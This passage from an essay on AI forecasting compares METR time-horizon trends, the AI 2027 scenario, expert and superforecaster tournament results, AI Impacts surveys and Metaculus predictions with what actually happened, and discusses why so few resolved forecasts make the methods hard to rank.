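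The horizon has since risen quickly. METR measured it at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. From there, the bending curve gives about 31 hours for September 2026, and steady doubling every 4.5 months gives 17. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, can reportedly do tasks that take a person about a working week. That is closer to the bending curve, but steady doubling every 3.5 months would fit just as well, and METR changed its tasks in between.

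Early in 2026 the forecasters also compared their own predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, published in April 2025, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the coder would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. Kokotajlo's own median forecast was 2028 when the scenario came out, and by late 2025 he had moved it to around 2030.

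Since then, the scenario's most important number has done better. The scenario has AI making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be in early 2026, and three times as fast in January 2027. As a rough comparison, METR's central estimates for Anthropic in October 2026, combined with the industry growth rates used earlier, imply that algorithms would be contributing 3.33 a year in natural logarithms, against 1.54 without AI's help. The ratio is about 2.2, between the scenario's two values. It depends on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, so it supports taking the scenario's pace seriously but doesn't confirm it.

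### How experts have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) made predictions and tried to persuade one another. The institute scored the early questions in 2025. The table shows the average probability each group had given to AI progressing as fast as it did.

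| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Their median date for the Olympiad result was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025.

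All four results depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would be wrong about all four. Across all the subjects in the tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the early questions. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on those questions and how much long-term risk they expected from AI.

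AI Impacts has surveyed larger numbers of researchers. It asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when machines could take over every occupation:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the last two surveys, the date for tasks moved thirteen years closer in about a year. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the dates in the two columns should be close together, but they are about 70 to 100 years apart. Most respondents answered only one of the questions, so few had to reconcile the two dates. Because the answers are so sensitive to wording, a survey median is a poor basis for planning, though the direction it moves is still informative.

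The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and the forecast dates for some of these have passed. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2024. OpenAI's Codex was doing so in 2021, about three years early. The same survey expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but they could not do so by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts. In results published in November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In this scenario, AI also writes prize-winning novels and develops cures for cancer on its own. If AI achieves only some of this by 2030, people will disagree about how to score the forecast.

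On the forecasting platform Metaculus, anyone can make a prediction and update it at any time. The median forecast for when a "weakly general" AI will appear fell from the early 2040s to about 2028 during the first half of 2022, then to around 2026 after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The question is still open at the end of 2026, so the first forecasts were probably much too late and the later ones somewhat too early.

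Part of the delay comes from the question's conditions. A single system must learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a competition that no longer runs. Exact conditions prevent arguments about what counts, but they can also make a forecast depend on whether anyone runs the test.

### Too few results to rank the methods

Even ten well-defined forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster well. Suppose someone gives ten independent events an 80% chance each, but such events happen only 60% of the time. The forecaster would still get at least eight right about 17% of the time. No one who has predicted a singularity has ten resolved forecasts of it, and forecasts about AI benchmarks are far from independent.

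In the resolved cases, trend extrapolation has also tended to be tested on short-range trends and the singularity argument on a single distant event. Moore's forecast of a two-year doubling has a better record than Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine, but the doubling was also easier to predict. A fair comparison would require trend forecasts that named a date for greater-than-human AI decades in advance, and those that exist, such as Cotra's, have not yet resolved.

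People also remember forecasts selectively. They remember Moore's law because it worked and the 1960 population forecast because its ending was absurd. Nobody keeps a list of the fitted technology curves that failed within five years. Kurzweil made so many predictions that admirers and critics can each find enough to support their view. The tournament avoids this problem because the institute wrote down every question in 2022 and scored the ones that came due, including those on which its own experts did badly.
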